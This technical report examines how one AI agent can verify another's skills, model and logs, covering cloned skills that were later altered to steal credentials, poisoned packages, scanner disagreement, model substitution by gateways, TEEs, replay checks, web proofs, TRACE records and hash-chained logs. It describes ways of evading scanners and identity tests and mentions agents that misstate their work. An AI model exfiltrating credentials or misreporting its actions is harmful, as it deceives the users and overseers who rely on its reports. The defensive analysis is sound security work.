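Neither Read nor Cornelißen reports whether the malicious versions carried a provenance attestation. If the attacker uploaded them directly, they probably had none that named Microsoft's repository and build job, since an outsider can't obtain one without taking over the job. In that case, an installer that required such an attestation would have refused both versions, while one that checked only the package name and project account would have accepted them, because the name and account were genuine. Cornelißen notes that users who had pinned an exact version or its hash were also safe.

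Fast detection helped less than one might expect. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company detected each version within three minutes of upload, but the first stayed on PyPI for half an hour.

Two earlier attacks show when provenance helps. In May, an attacker uploaded malicious versions of durabletask, another Microsoft package, straight to PyPI. StepSecurity points out that the project didn't use trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts uploads only from a named build job, not from anyone with the password. Trusted publishing would have blocked the attack. AsyncAPI, an open-source project, did use it. In July, an attacker pushed malicious code to AsyncAPI's repository under the identity of the project's own bot, and trusted publishing, in Microsoft's words, "became the delivery mechanism". Provenance for such a package can be accurate, because the official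 job did build it from the official repository, even though that repository contained the attacker's code. After the durabletask attack, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, advised developers to stop treating attestation badges as a sign that a package is safe to install.

### Clones that changed later

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that the research group Zenity Labs uncovered on Skills.sh in the summer of 2026. The attackers copied existing skills and published them under names that users could mistake for the originals. The copies were harmless at first, but once the copies had enough installations, the attackers added instructions to gather SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them off.

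One family of these skills reached 1.7 million installations. The number of victims is different, because one person can install a skill many times and some installations may no longer have existed when the change was made. Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had identified, but installed copies remain until users delete them.

The attackers could have signed every harmless and harmful version with their own key, so a signature would have helped only users who knew which publisher to expect. A pinned hash would have protected early users from the altered files, but anyone who first installed the skill after the change would have pinned the malicious version.

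### How common malicious skills are

Estimates range from a fraction of a percent to nearly half of all skills, mainly because some researchers count skills that a person has examined and judged malicious, while others count skills that a scanner has flagged. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) produced the largest hand-checked count here by building a detector, running it on about 150,000 skills and reviewing the 620 it flagged.

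| Study | Skills examined | Date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 from a ClawHub archive | February 2026 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | February 2026 | At least one critical scanner finding | 534 (13.4%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 from seven registries | About March 2026 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 400 (0.27%) |
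| Holzbauer and colleagues | 62,219 from Skills.sh | March 2026 | Flagged by at least one scanner | 12,004 (19.3%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 14,244 from ClawHub | March 2026 | Flagged by the OpenClaw scanner | 5,973 (41.9%) |

The two hand-checked shares differ by a factor of seven, partly because the teams treated copies differently. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted a malicious skill again each time it appeared under a new name or author, and one party alone had uploaded more than 40 skills with the same pattern. The time and place also matter, because ClawHub was the target of a coordinated malware campaign in February. Both counts are minimums, because the Snyk team didn't have time to review everything its scanner had flagged, and neither team could confirm a malicious skill that its own tool had missed.

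Numbers also change meaning as people repeat them. Snyk's report found 1,467 skills with a security issue of some kind, which could be as mild as reading public web pages that might contain hostile text. It confirmed 76 malicious payloads. The headline of Snyk's own blog post called all 1,467 "malicious payloads", and Wang and colleagues repeat that phrase.

Some have also claimed that 12% or 20% of ClawHub is malicious. In an archive the size of Snyk's, that would be about 480 or 800 skills. For 12% to be right, almost every skill with a critical finding would have to be malicious, and 20% is more than the number of skills with critical findings. Such shares are possible for a young registry during a wave of bulk uploads, but they are much closer to the rates at which scanners flag skills than to either of the hand-checked shares in the table.

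### Why scanners disagree

Scanners disagree about which skills are malicious, which limits how well they can fill the gap that signatures leave. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five. The researchers' own scanner, built on the language model GPT-5.3, flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's open-source scanner had flagged. It flagged about 27% of all Skills.sh skills, so a warning from Cisco's scanner made a warning from the GPT-based one only slightly more likely.

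Most of these warnings are probably false alarms. On Skills.sh, the scanner with the fewest warnings flagged 3.79% of skills. If 0.27% of skills are malicious, as Wang and colleagues' count suggests, only about 7% of that scanner's warnings would be right even if it caught every malicious skill. Even if the true share of malicious skills were several times higher, most warnings would still be wrong.

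One reason for the disagreement is that harmful and legitimate skills can perform the same actions. Firmis Labs, a small security vendor, found that skills for security work set off its detection rules unusually often, because a tool that needs to read SSH keys looks like one that steals them. Another is that the harm may not be in any single file. Wang and colleagues give the example of a skill for fixing remote-access problems. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, a configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it to a server. Each file looks like ordinary troubleshooting, and the theft is visible only to someone who traces the credentials across the files.

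Different kinds of scanner also miss different attacks. Fixed rules miss attacks written in plain English or in rearranged code. Language models can interpret plain English, but text inside the skill can mislead them. Running the skill in an isolated test environment reveals only the actions that the test happens to trigger.

Scanner makers' own accuracy figures can overstate how many malicious skills their scanners catch. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh. However, they had found the malicious skills by reviewing what the scanner flagged, so any skill it missed entirely could not lower the detection rate.

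More context removes many false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues had a language model review 2,887 cases in which both Cisco's scanner and their own had flagged a skill, comparing the skill with the documentation and code in its repository. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. Two reviewers examined 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign. The 0.52% is a share of flagged skills and leaves out ClawHub, so it is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious. The model received only a few hundred lines from each repository. Attackers who cloned an entire project along with its skill, much as the Skills.sh attackers cloned skills, might well pass this comparison.

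### Four levels of verification

Metere proposes treating every skill, signed or not, as untrusted code until someone has verified what it does. Until then, a person has to approve each action that the harness cannot undo by itself, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file on someone else's server. The harness holds reversible actions, such as changes to a local file, in a buffer and can roll them back.

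Asking a person every time is safe only if the person reads the requests. If B writes a copy to an outside server every 30 seconds, someone has to approve 2,880 actions a day and will soon approve them without looking. Metere therefore adds a verification level to the signed manifest, and a higher level means fewer interruptions.

| Level | Who vouches for the skill | What the harness does with an irreversible action |
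|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nobody; this is the default | Asks a person every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer who has examined the skill | Approves and logs it if the manifest declares it |
| Tested | A signer authorised for this level, after a test with hostile agents | As for "declared", but also ends the session if the log doesn't match what changed |
| Formal | As for "tested", plus a proof from an analysis tool | As for "tested" |

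At the "declared" level, the signer stakes their professional reputation on the statement that the skill uses only the specific capabilities listed in its manifest, such as reading under a certain path or connecting to a certain host. The "tested" level requires a trial in which several agents with destructive instructions use the skill, and the log must match the changes to a set of files. The operator, or an automated pipeline the operator has authorised, runs this trial before the agent starts work.

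The harness rejects a manifest that claims a higher level than its signer is allowed to attest. The level can't rise during a session, and the agent can't edit a loaded skill without approval and a log entry. Metere prefers four fixed levels to a continuous trust score because an agent might argue its way to a higher score a little at a time.

Metere's paper is inconsistent about how the harness handles actions that the manifest doesn't declare. In one passage the harness refuses them whatever the skill asks for, while in another it checks the operator's policy, which may leave the decision to a person. Automatic refusal gives A a firm limit on what B's skill can do, but if a person decides, the limit depends on how carefully that person reviews each request.

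The levels would have worked best against the cloned skills. A level applies to one exact version, so the altered skills would have dropped back to "unverified", and a person would have had to approve sending the credentials. AIR's skill would have kept any level it had earned before AIR replaced the page, because its files never changed. If its manifest had declared the right to run downloaded installers, which a skill that installs software could plausibly need, the harness would have approved the script automatically. The levels offer no protection against the poisoned agent-framework, because the malicious code ran whenever Python started, outside any gate that checks an agent's tool calls. Metere also explicitly excludes attackers who have compromised the harness.

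### What a proof of containment would cover

Metere calls the "formal" level aspirational. It requires a proof, which a computer can check, that the skill's behaviour stays within its declared capabilities. If *C* is the declared set and ops(*s*, *x*) is the set of operations that skill *s* performs on input *x*, each with its target, the claim is:

ops(*s*, *x*) ⊆ *C* for every input *x*

A cannot tell from B's log alone that B touched nothing else. If A had a proof that the copying skill can only read A's file and write the copy, A would need to rely much less on the log, at least for what this skill does.

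For a script, such a proof is feasible in principle. The rules of the programming language determine what each line does, so an analysis tool can work out a set that includes every operation the script could perform, then check that this set lies within *C*. The analysis gets harder if the script builds commands while it runs, and fails if the script downloads more code, as AIR's skill had the agent do.

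No fixed rules determine what a model will do with the instructions in SKILL.md. "Remove leftover files when you finish" may lead one model to delete a temporary folder and another to delete the original. The result also depends on the conversation, the other skills the agent has loaded and any web page it has just read. A sound proof has to cover everything the model might do in response. Without a reliable theory of the model, that includes every operation the harness makes available, so the wording of the instructions adds nothing to the proof.

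It is more practical to prove that the gate enforces containment. If every tool call has to pass through software that refuses anything outside *C*, containment holds no matter what the model writes. The gate is ordinary software with fixed rules, so the usual methods of proof apply to it. But it has to refuse undeclared operations outright rather than ask a person for approval, because nobody can prove what the person will answer. The declared capabilities also have to be narrow, since permission to run any command allows almost everything.

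Even a perfect proof of containment would not have exposed the troubleshooting skill that Wang and colleagues describe. Its manifest could declare that it reads the user's configuration files and connects to a support server. The skill could then send the credentials to the attacker while performing only those two operations. Ruling out the theft would require tracing the data to prove that nothing from the credentials file ends up in the upload.

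## Proving which model and code actually ran

B's second claim was that it runs model M. Even if all its files come from the right publishers, B has a motive to charge for M while running a cheaper model. Suppose M costs B $10 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) and a smaller model costs $1. If B sends 30% of its work to the smaller model, its average cost falls to $7.30, and customers may not notice because most of their answers still come from M.

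B can also be cheated. Many agents rent their model through a gateway, a company that resells access to models from several developers, and the gateway has the same motive to cheat as B. So A needs to know both whether B asked for M and whether the gateway served it.

### How often services swap models

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call a complete model swap "substitution" and a partial one "dilution". They cite another 2026 study of shadow APIs (unofficial resellers of model access), in which about 45.8% of the endpoints (the addresses that take requests) failed a model identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 behaved like GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model. Another study they cite found silent downgrades, model switches and billing discrepancies at live gateways. Some of these problems may be due to misconfiguration, and the 45.8% figure for unofficial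 resellers doesn't apply to developers who serve their own models.

### Testing from the outside

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) shows that comparing a service's score on a public benchmark with the published score often fails to reveal which model ran. Quantised models, which store their numbers with fewer bits so that they cost less to run, scored so close to full-precision models that ordinary variation between runs could hide the difference. A provider can also keep its temperature setting (which controls how random the output is) secret and blame a low score on that.

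Zhang and colleagues' test, IRIS, uses requests for random digits, numbers or coin flips instead. Language models are poor at randomness, and each has its own habits. The auditor first collects answers from a trusted source of M and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier on 179 features of the text, such as how often each symbol appears. Each answer *y* from the suspect service gets a score:

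*s*(*y*) = −log P(M | *y*)

The score is high when the answer is unusual for M. To detect substitution, the auditor averages the scores over many answers and compares the average with a threshold that the real M's average rarely exceeds.

Dilution is harder to detect because most answers come from M. To detect it, the auditor counts "tells", single answers with unusually high scores. If M produces tells at rate *a*, the substitute at rate *q*, and the service at rate *t*, the substitute's share of the traffic is about (*t* − *a*)/(*q* − *a*). For example, if *a* = 2%, *q* = 42% and *t* = 14%, the substitute answers 30% of the requests.

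In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected 30% dilution in an average of 85% of cases and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest services. These figures cover only pairs of models whose behaviour differs enough for the test to work. When the classifier had already learned to recognise the substitute model, the estimated share was within 0.04 of the true one.

A positive result doesn't establish fraud. Zhang and colleagues also compared providers that offered the same model, and IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs. The differences in quantisation and low-level software were real, but a provider may have disclosed them or may not consider them a change of model.

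A dishonest gateway could also pass the test. It could recognise requests for random digits and send only those to the real M, and Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a weaker model was fine-tuned to fool such tests. Even a pass obtained without cheating is evidence only about the service during the test period, while A needs to know what ran on one particular job. A may not be able to send prompts to B's model at all.

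### Evidence about a particular run

There are four ways to get evidence about the run itself. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) gives the overhead estimates below for all of them except replay.

| Method | Approximate cost | What A has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment (TEE) that runs the model | 1 to 1.3 times the normal running time | The chip maker, the TEE's design and the published measurement |
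| Replay | One more model run for each job checked | The verifier, and M's ability to give nearly the same answer twice |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 100 to 10,000 times the normal running time | The cryptography and the published hash of M's weights |
| Web proof | 2 to 5 times the normal response time | A notary that takes part in the session, and the company that serves M |

### Trusted hardware

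A TEE is a protected area of a processor that keeps out other software on the machine, including the operating system. When B starts its serving software inside one, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded code, called the measurement. The hardware then signs the measurement and A's nonce with a key that the chip maker has certified. A, or a verifier acting for A, checks the certificate chain and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the reference value for the approved software.

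If the measurement covers only the serving program, B can start the approved program and load the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of a cheaper model. The measured program therefore has to hash the weights as it loads them, and either include that hash in the evidence or refuse any weights but M's. B could also run the approved software in a TEE to produce the evidence, but do A's job on another machine. To prevent this, the software in the TEE generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in the signed evidence. If A encrypts its order with that key, only software inside the attested TEE can read it.

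A has to believe three things that it can't check from the evidence: that the chip maker designed the TEE properly and kept its own signing keys safe, that the reference value belongs to software somebody competent has examined, and that nobody has extracted the attestation key from the hardware.

Physical access makes key extraction much easier. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which they extracted attestation keys from a fully updated Intel server they had physical access to. Someone with such a key can sign evidence for a TEE that doesn't exist. This is a serious weakness because the machine's owner has physical access and is often the party A wants to check. Evidence from a TEE is more reliable if the machine is in a data centre that B can't enter, although A then has to trust the data centre's operator.

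Few services offer such evidence. A company that sells access to its model over the internet would have to change its serving systems to produce it, and Zhou notes that most current services lack the necessary hardware.

### Releasing a model only to approved software

Developers of confidential models can use the same measurement to decide who may run them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (September 2026) describes a proposed format called the Weight Custody Manifest. The developer encrypts the weights and, together with a custodian, signs a manifest that identifies them and lists the approved measurements. A key-release service sends a fresh challenge to the customer's TEE and checks the evidence it returns. If the measurement is on the list, the service encrypts the model's key so that only that TEE can read it. The permission must be renewed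 periodically, and if it lapses, the TEE must stop serving the model and erase the key.

In the article's demonstration, the service released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The demonstration used invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key, with no TEE or model, so it tested only the decision rule.

These manifests mainly protect the developer against theft. They help A less, because a customer who has properly unlocked M can still send A's job to another model. A would need evidence that its own job went through the TEE that holds M.

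### Replay

In replay, a verifier reruns recorded jobs on M and compares the results with B's. (This is unrelated to the replay attack, in which an agent reuses old evidence.) Replay requires no special hardware, but the verifier needs access to the same version of M and to each job's input, settings and random seed. The input must come from a record that the sender signed, because otherwise B could invent an input that fits its output.

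If M always gives the same output for a given input, the verifier can require an exact match. Otherwise, Zhou uses a similarity score called CharMatch, which is the number of positions at which both texts have the same character, divided by the length of the longer text. B passes if the score is at least a threshold θ.

Replaying every job would at least double the computing cost, so a verifier normally takes a sample. Zhou's bounded divergence theorem gives the largest share of bad jobs that a clean sample could have missed. Let *p* be the share of B's jobs on which its output would fail the comparison with M:

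1. One randomly chosen job passes with probability 1 − *p*.
2. All of *n* independently chosen jobs pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. Choose a small probability α and find the value ε for which (1 − ε)ⁿ = α. If *p* were larger than ε, a clean sample would have a probability below α.
4. Solving for ε gives ε = 1 − α^(1/*n*). After *n* passes and no failures, A can therefore state with confidence 1 − α that *p* ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*).

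With α = 0.05, ε is 4.95% after 59 passed checks and 0.997% after 299. At this confidence level, ε is about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of passed checks.

A bound of 1% can still allow harm. If B makes 2,880 copies a day, 299 clean checks are compatible with 28 bad copies a day. B could misbehave only on the most valuable files.

The theorem also assumes that the checks are a random sample of real jobs and that B can't predict them. If B recognises a check, it can run M for that job and something else for the rest, and the bound then applies only to the checks. It is safest for B to sign all its outputs before the verifier chooses which jobs to rerun. The bound also doesn't cover jobs that B does after the sampling period.

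Each check must also catch any divergence. If the comparison detects only half of them, the bound doubles, and up to 9.9% of jobs could still diverge after 59 passes. False alarms are also a problem. If an honest B fails 5% of checks because M's wording varies, it has only about a 5% chance of passing 59 in a row. So the method works only for a model that reproduces its own answers closely.

Zhou measured this for nine models from seven providers, all since superseded by newer versions. Each model answered the same prompts repeatedly at temperature 0, the setting that should give the least variation. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average CharMatch between its own answers, at 0.987, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 0.169. Answers from different models scored 0.114 on average. The paper reports 5,400 calls, but the nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions it describes would make 9,000.

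Part of the spread comes from CharMatch itself. If one answer begins with "Your file" and another with "The file", every later character is one place off, and the score collapses even though the meaning is the same. At the best single threshold in Zhou's data, θ = 0.146, the rates of false passes and false alarms add up to about 43%, far from the near-perfect comparison that the theorem needs. Zhou proposes combining four similarity measures and flagging a job if any of them is too low, which catches more substitutions but also produces more false alarms.

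Replay worked well in a different experiment. Zhou fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to contain hidden harmful behaviours and then ran replay checks on them. The checks detected at least 90% of the altered models in each of 357 configurations, and ten checks were enough to detect 99% on average. The fine-tuning had changed the models' wording even on harmless prompts, so the checks didn't have to trigger the hidden behaviour. Zhou cautions that an attacker who trains a model to keep its wording stable may evade detection more often.

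Much of the variation in the nine-model study probably comes from how providers run their models. Zhou cites one study in which more than 98% of tokens matched when the sampling settings were fixed, and another in which output was identical every time on a fixed type of graphics processor. Replay is therefore most useful for open models on known hardware. It also tests only the model, so a verifier can confirm that M, given the logged input, would have output the request to copy the file, but not that the tool made the copy.

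### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to rerun the job or trust a chip. B first publishes a commitment to M's weights, a kind of hash that fixes them without revealing them. Software then translates the model's whole calculation into a very long list of simple equations. For each job, B produces a short proof that the committed weights, applied to this input, give this output. A can check the proof in milliseconds and never sees the weights. But A still needs a reason to believe the commitment was made from M's weights.

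The proof is slow to produce. Zhou cites about 120 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, a figure taken from a system called BAID. That is four times the whole deadline for A's file copy, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. Grigor and colleagues are more pessimistic. They consider the method practical only for models about the size of GPT-2, from 2019, and cite a proof that took about 15 seconds for a network with 61,000 parameters.

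These two figures are hard to reconcile because BAID's model has over 100,000 times as many parameters, but its proof takes only eight times as long. Different proof systems and hardware may explain some of the gap. Both papers took their numbers from other work, so neither figure is a good basis for predicting how long proofs would take for a particular service.

Zhou offers a proof that needs much less computation but covers only the comparison step of a replay. It shows that two texts reach the required CharMatch score without revealing either text, and takes about 0.17 seconds for 1,024 characters. It doesn't show that M generated the second text, so A has to trust whoever did the rerun. The advantage is privacy, which matters if A's prompts are confidential.

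### Proofs from web sessions

Most agents call a model over the internet rather than running one themselves. If B calls M at its developer's address, a record of that web session could show A what B asked and what came back. But A couldn't trust an ordinary record, because B and the server share the keys that protect the session, and B could use them to fabricate a conversation.

Grigor and colleagues use web proofs to prevent this. A notary, a third party that B doesn't control, joins B's side of the encrypted connection:

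1. B and the notary each hold part of the session's keys, so neither can complete the session alone.
2. B sends its request and reads the answer. The notary sees only encrypted data.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the session.
4. B shows A the relevant parts and hides others, such as its password for the service.
5. A checks these parts against the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

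The model's developer doesn't have to change anything, which makes this the easiest of the four methods to add to an existing commercial service. In tests with five models, the first message took 16% to 77% longer than a direct call. The delay grows because each later request contains the whole conversation so far, and the 32nd message took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long as a direct call. By then, four of the five models had exceeded a threefold overhead, although Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below that. Summarising older parts of the conversation would limit the growth.

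If the notary colludes with B, or B steals the notary's signing key, B can produce valid proofs of conversations that never took place. To reduce this risk, several organisations can share the notary's role, or the notary can run inside a TEE. Using a TEE made 32-message sessions about 12% slower.

A valid proof also doesn't stop B from asking M ten times and showing only the answer it likes. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't protect against reuse of old proofs either, though a nonce from A in the request would help.

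More importantly, a web proof shows which server answered, but not which model it ran. Grigor and colleagues assume that the company behind the address is honest. That may be reasonable if B calls M's developer directly. If B uses a gateway, the proof shows only that the gateway received a request for M and sent something back. The shadow APIs cheated in exactly this situation. B can then prove its own honesty, but A still doesn't know whether M did the work.

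The methods can be combined. In Grigor and colleagues' framework, VET, an agent publishes an identity document that lists its model and tools and how to verify each one. Their example is a trading agent that fetches public market prices through a TEE and uses web proofs for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, because those calls contain passwords and private prompts. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds on average. To accept the complete record, A has to trust every component's method, so each addition brings another party that could fail.

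### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to put much of this evidence into one standard record. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) took over its governance on 25 August and reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, though downloads don't show how many organisations use it. The specification, *TRACE v0.1*, is a developer preview that may still change. It mostly combines existing standards, including SLSA for build provenance and SPIFFE for identity.

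The specification includes an example record for an agent that processes payments. The table lists the record's fields and where the information in each would have to come from.

| Field | Content | Origin of the information |
|---|---|---|
| eat_profile, iat | Version of the format; time of issue | The software that writes the record |
| subject | The agent's identity | The operator's identity system |
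| model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | The software in the TEE if it loaded the weights, otherwise the model's provider |
| runtime | Type of TEE, measurement, and an address for checking it | The processor, for the measurement |
| policy | Hash and version of the rules, and whether they are enforced | The software in the TEE |
| data_class | A label, here "confidential" | Whoever classified the data |
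| tool_transcript | Hash of the list of tool calls, and their number | The software in the TEE |
| build_provenance | SLSA level, build service and hash of the build | The build service |
| appraisal | A verifier's verdict and the policy behind it | The verifier |
| transparency | Link to an entry in a public registry | The registry |
| cnf | A public key tied to the record | The holder of the private key |

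One signature covers all the fields, but only the measurement comes directly from the hardware. In the example, the model field names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gives a hash of its weights. An agent that calls this model over the internet can't compute that hash, because Anthropic doesn't release the weights. The TEE would measure the agent's harness, and the hash would be a copy of whatever Anthropic had stated.

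The example also contains a mistake that a verifier ought to catch. The time of issue converts to 23 June 2025, but the registry link is dated 23 June 2026.

### Whether TRACE can prove what an agent did

OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, has said that widespread use of TRACE would make it possible to limit what agents may do and to "prove what they actually did" (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). The file copy is a good test of this claim.

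Suppose B's harness runs in a TEE and produces a TRACE record with three tool calls: read the file, write the copy, compare the two. If the TEE is sound, A learns that the approved harness ran and produced the transcript. B's operator couldn't have changed the transcript afterwards without changing its hash. This is much better evidence than a log from an ordinary machine, where the operator could have written anything.

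But the record would look equally valid in several cases where B had broken its promise. A fault in the approved harness might let some tool calls bypass the transcript, so B could read the neighbouring folder without a fourth call appearing. The storage server might reply "copied" without storing anything, and the transcript would contain that reply. Or text on a web page might cause the model to send A's file to a stranger. The measurement wouldn't change, because the code is the same, and if the policy allowed the transfer, "enforce" would be accurate too. The transfer would appear in the transcript, but the record contains only a hash and a number, so A would have to obtain the full transcript and read it.

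Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, makes a more modest claim in the Linux Foundation's announcement, where he describes TRACE as a way to verify what ran, which policies were enforced and how systems interacted with sensitive data. In his Agentic AI Foundation article on model custody, he also points out that an approved measurement doesn't establish that the software is safe. If the approved software can export data, the attested copy can too.

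Fulkerson's statement would be nearly true if someone had examined the harness and confirmed that every tool call passes through it and is recorded in the transcript. Even then, TRACE would prove only which calls the agent made and which replies it received. A would still have to check the second site to find out whether the file arrived.

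## Execution logs that reveal tampering

To find out what the hash in a TRACE record represents, A has to read B's log. That log is usually an ordinary file or database on B's own machine. Many developers record agent runs in the OpenTelemetry format, and Zhou points out that anyone with access to the storage can change, delete or reorder the entries undetected. If someone outside B holds a small piece of evidence, cryptography can reveal that B's operator edited the log, though it can't prevent the edit.

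### A chain of four entries

The simplest method is a hash chain, in which each hash covers one entry and the hash before it:

*h*ₖ = SHA-256(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ entryₖ)

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed public value. The last hash depends on every entry, so it is a fingerprint of the whole log.

Suppose B's harness logs A's job in four entries, and the second shows that B read a folder it had promised not to touch. B's operator changes this entry to "Read A's file again" and leaves the rest alone. Anyone who recomputes the chain from the top then gets these results:

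| Entry | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read A's file | *h*₁ | *h*₁ |
| 2. ~~Read the folder next to it~~ Read A's file again | *h*₂ | *h*₂′ |
| 3. Wrote the copy | *h*₃ | *h*₃′ |
| 4. Compared the two files | *h*₄ | *h*₄′ |

The last three hashes no longer match, although the operator changed only one entry. But the operator can recompute them and replace the stored values with *h*₂′, *h*₃′ and *h*₄′, which takes microseconds and leaves the log consistent. B's signature on the final hash does not prevent the tampering, because the operator has B's key and can also sign *h*₄′.

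The operator can't change A's copy of *h*₄. If B's harness signed *h*₄ and sent it to A when the job ended, A can detect the edit because the altered log produces *h*₄′ instead. A copy of *h*₂ or *h*₃ would also reveal the edit, but *h*₁ would not, because it covers only the first entry. A can also show the mismatch to others, since B signed a hash that the altered log doesn't produce. B must send the hash before the edit for A to detect it this way.

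### Merkle trees

To check one entry against a later hash in a chain, A needs every entry in between, or at least the hash of each. A's four entries may lie among millions from B's other customers. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) considers a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event is in the log takes an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB, with a hash chain, and about 3 KB with the paper's own design.

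It builds on the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For B's four entries, with H as the hash function:

*p* = H(H(entry₁) ‖ H(entry₂))

*q* = H(H(entry₃) ‖ H(entry₄))

root = H(*p* ‖ *q*)

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, B sends A the entry, the hash of entry 1, and *q*. A hashes entry 2, combines the result with the hash of entry 1 to get *p*, combines *p* with *q*, and compares the result with the root it holds. This membership proof needs two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries therefore needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is roughly 1.05 million), or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

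The root changes whenever B adds an entry, so A also needs to know that today's log still contains yesterday's. Crosby and Wallach devised a second kind of proof for this, which gives A just enough hashes to compute both the old root and the new one. If B's log has grown from four entries to eight, B sends only one hash, *r*, which covers the four new entries, and A checks that H(old root ‖ *r*) equals the new root. If B had altered entry 2 in the meantime, it couldn't find an *r* that passes this check.

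The tree can also cover labels on the entries. A could then ask for every entry about its own files and verify that B had left none out. A log keeper can use the same method to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. Both uses work only if whoever submits an entry labels it correctly.

Crosby and Wallach insist that a log reveals tampering only if somebody audits it. If B knows that nobody will check a root, it can rewrite the entries that only that root protects. Auditors don't have to check every root, but B must not be able to predict which ones they will skip.

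### What these structures do not prevent

B can still cut off the end of the log. If entry 4 recorded that the two files differed, B could delete it and present the first three entries, which form a valid chain ending in *h*₃. Sequence numbers would reveal a missing entry in the middle, but the remaining entries are numbered 1, 2, 3, with no gap. A can detect the cut if it holds *h*₄, or if it expects every log to end with a closing entry that gives the total number of entries.

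When no customer is waiting for a final hash, B can send its latest one to an outside timestamping service at fixed intervals. Crosby and Wallach mention printing it in a newspaper. The timestamp proves that the entries covered by the hash existed by then, so later changes to them can be detected. Newer entries are unprotected until the next timestamp. If B gets one every hour, its operator can still rewrite up to an hour of work, or 120 consecutive 30-second jobs.

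B can also keep two logs and show them to different readers. Say B has 10 GB of free storage and promises 8 GB to A and 5 GB to another customer. Each customer sees a log that contains only the promise made to them, is consistent, and matches the signed hash they hold. The two customers can discover the fraud only by comparing hashes, either directly or through a witness, an outside party that collects B's signed hashes from everyone B deals with. The witness asks B for one chain that contains all of those hashes, which B can't produce.

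An event that B never logged is harder to detect, because B assigns the sequence numbers itself and can skip an event without leaving a gap. The remedy is for both sides of an exchange to sign. When A sends an order, it logs the order and includes a signed hash of its own log. B checks the signature, logs the receipt and returns a signed hash of its log. A can then prove that B received the order, and B can't invent an order that A never sent. But when B reads a folder on its own disk, no other party signs anything. A would have evidence of the read only if the folder were on a server run by another company that logged the read.

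No log structure prevents B from writing a false entry. If B enters a false copying time, the chain preserves it like any other entry. The risk is greater when the model writes the entries itself, because agents sometimes misstate their work. A needs a second source, such as a receipt in which the storage server at the second site signs the file's hash and arrival time. B could then misstate the result only with the server's help.

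### What PeerReview can prove

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) combines several of these remedies in a system for networks of computers with different owners. Each computer, or node, keeps a hash chain of its messages, and both sides sign every exchange. Each node's witnesses, which are other nodes, collect its signed hashes, fetch its log, and check that all the hashes lie on a single chain. They then feed the logged inputs to a reference copy of the node's software and compare the outputs with the logged ones.

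PeerReview "exposes" a node when a witness has proof that any other node can check. The proof can show that the node altered its log, kept two versions of it, or sent a message that the correct software would not have sent. If a node fails to answer, PeerReview only "suspects" it, because a slow network looks the same to other nodes. The node can clear itself by answering later.

In one test, three faulty nodes in an email network denied having an object that a user had stored on them. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer, even though the user who stored the object and the user who requested it were never online at the same time.

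PeerReview is guaranteed to eventually catch every fault that affects a correct node (one that follows the protocol), provided that every faulty node has at least one correct witness. If all of a faulty node's witnesses are also faulty, its faults may go unnoticed. Even then, nobody can frame a correct node, because nobody can forge its signatures. Sometimes PeerReview catches only an accomplice that passed on the effects of a fault, not the node that caused the fault.

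If witnesses are chosen at random, each node needs only a few to make it very likely that at least one is not faulty. Suppose at most 10% of 1,000 nodes are faulty and each node has six witnesses. The chance that all six witnesses of a given node are faulty is about one in a million, and the chance that this happens to at least one node in the network is about one in a thousand.

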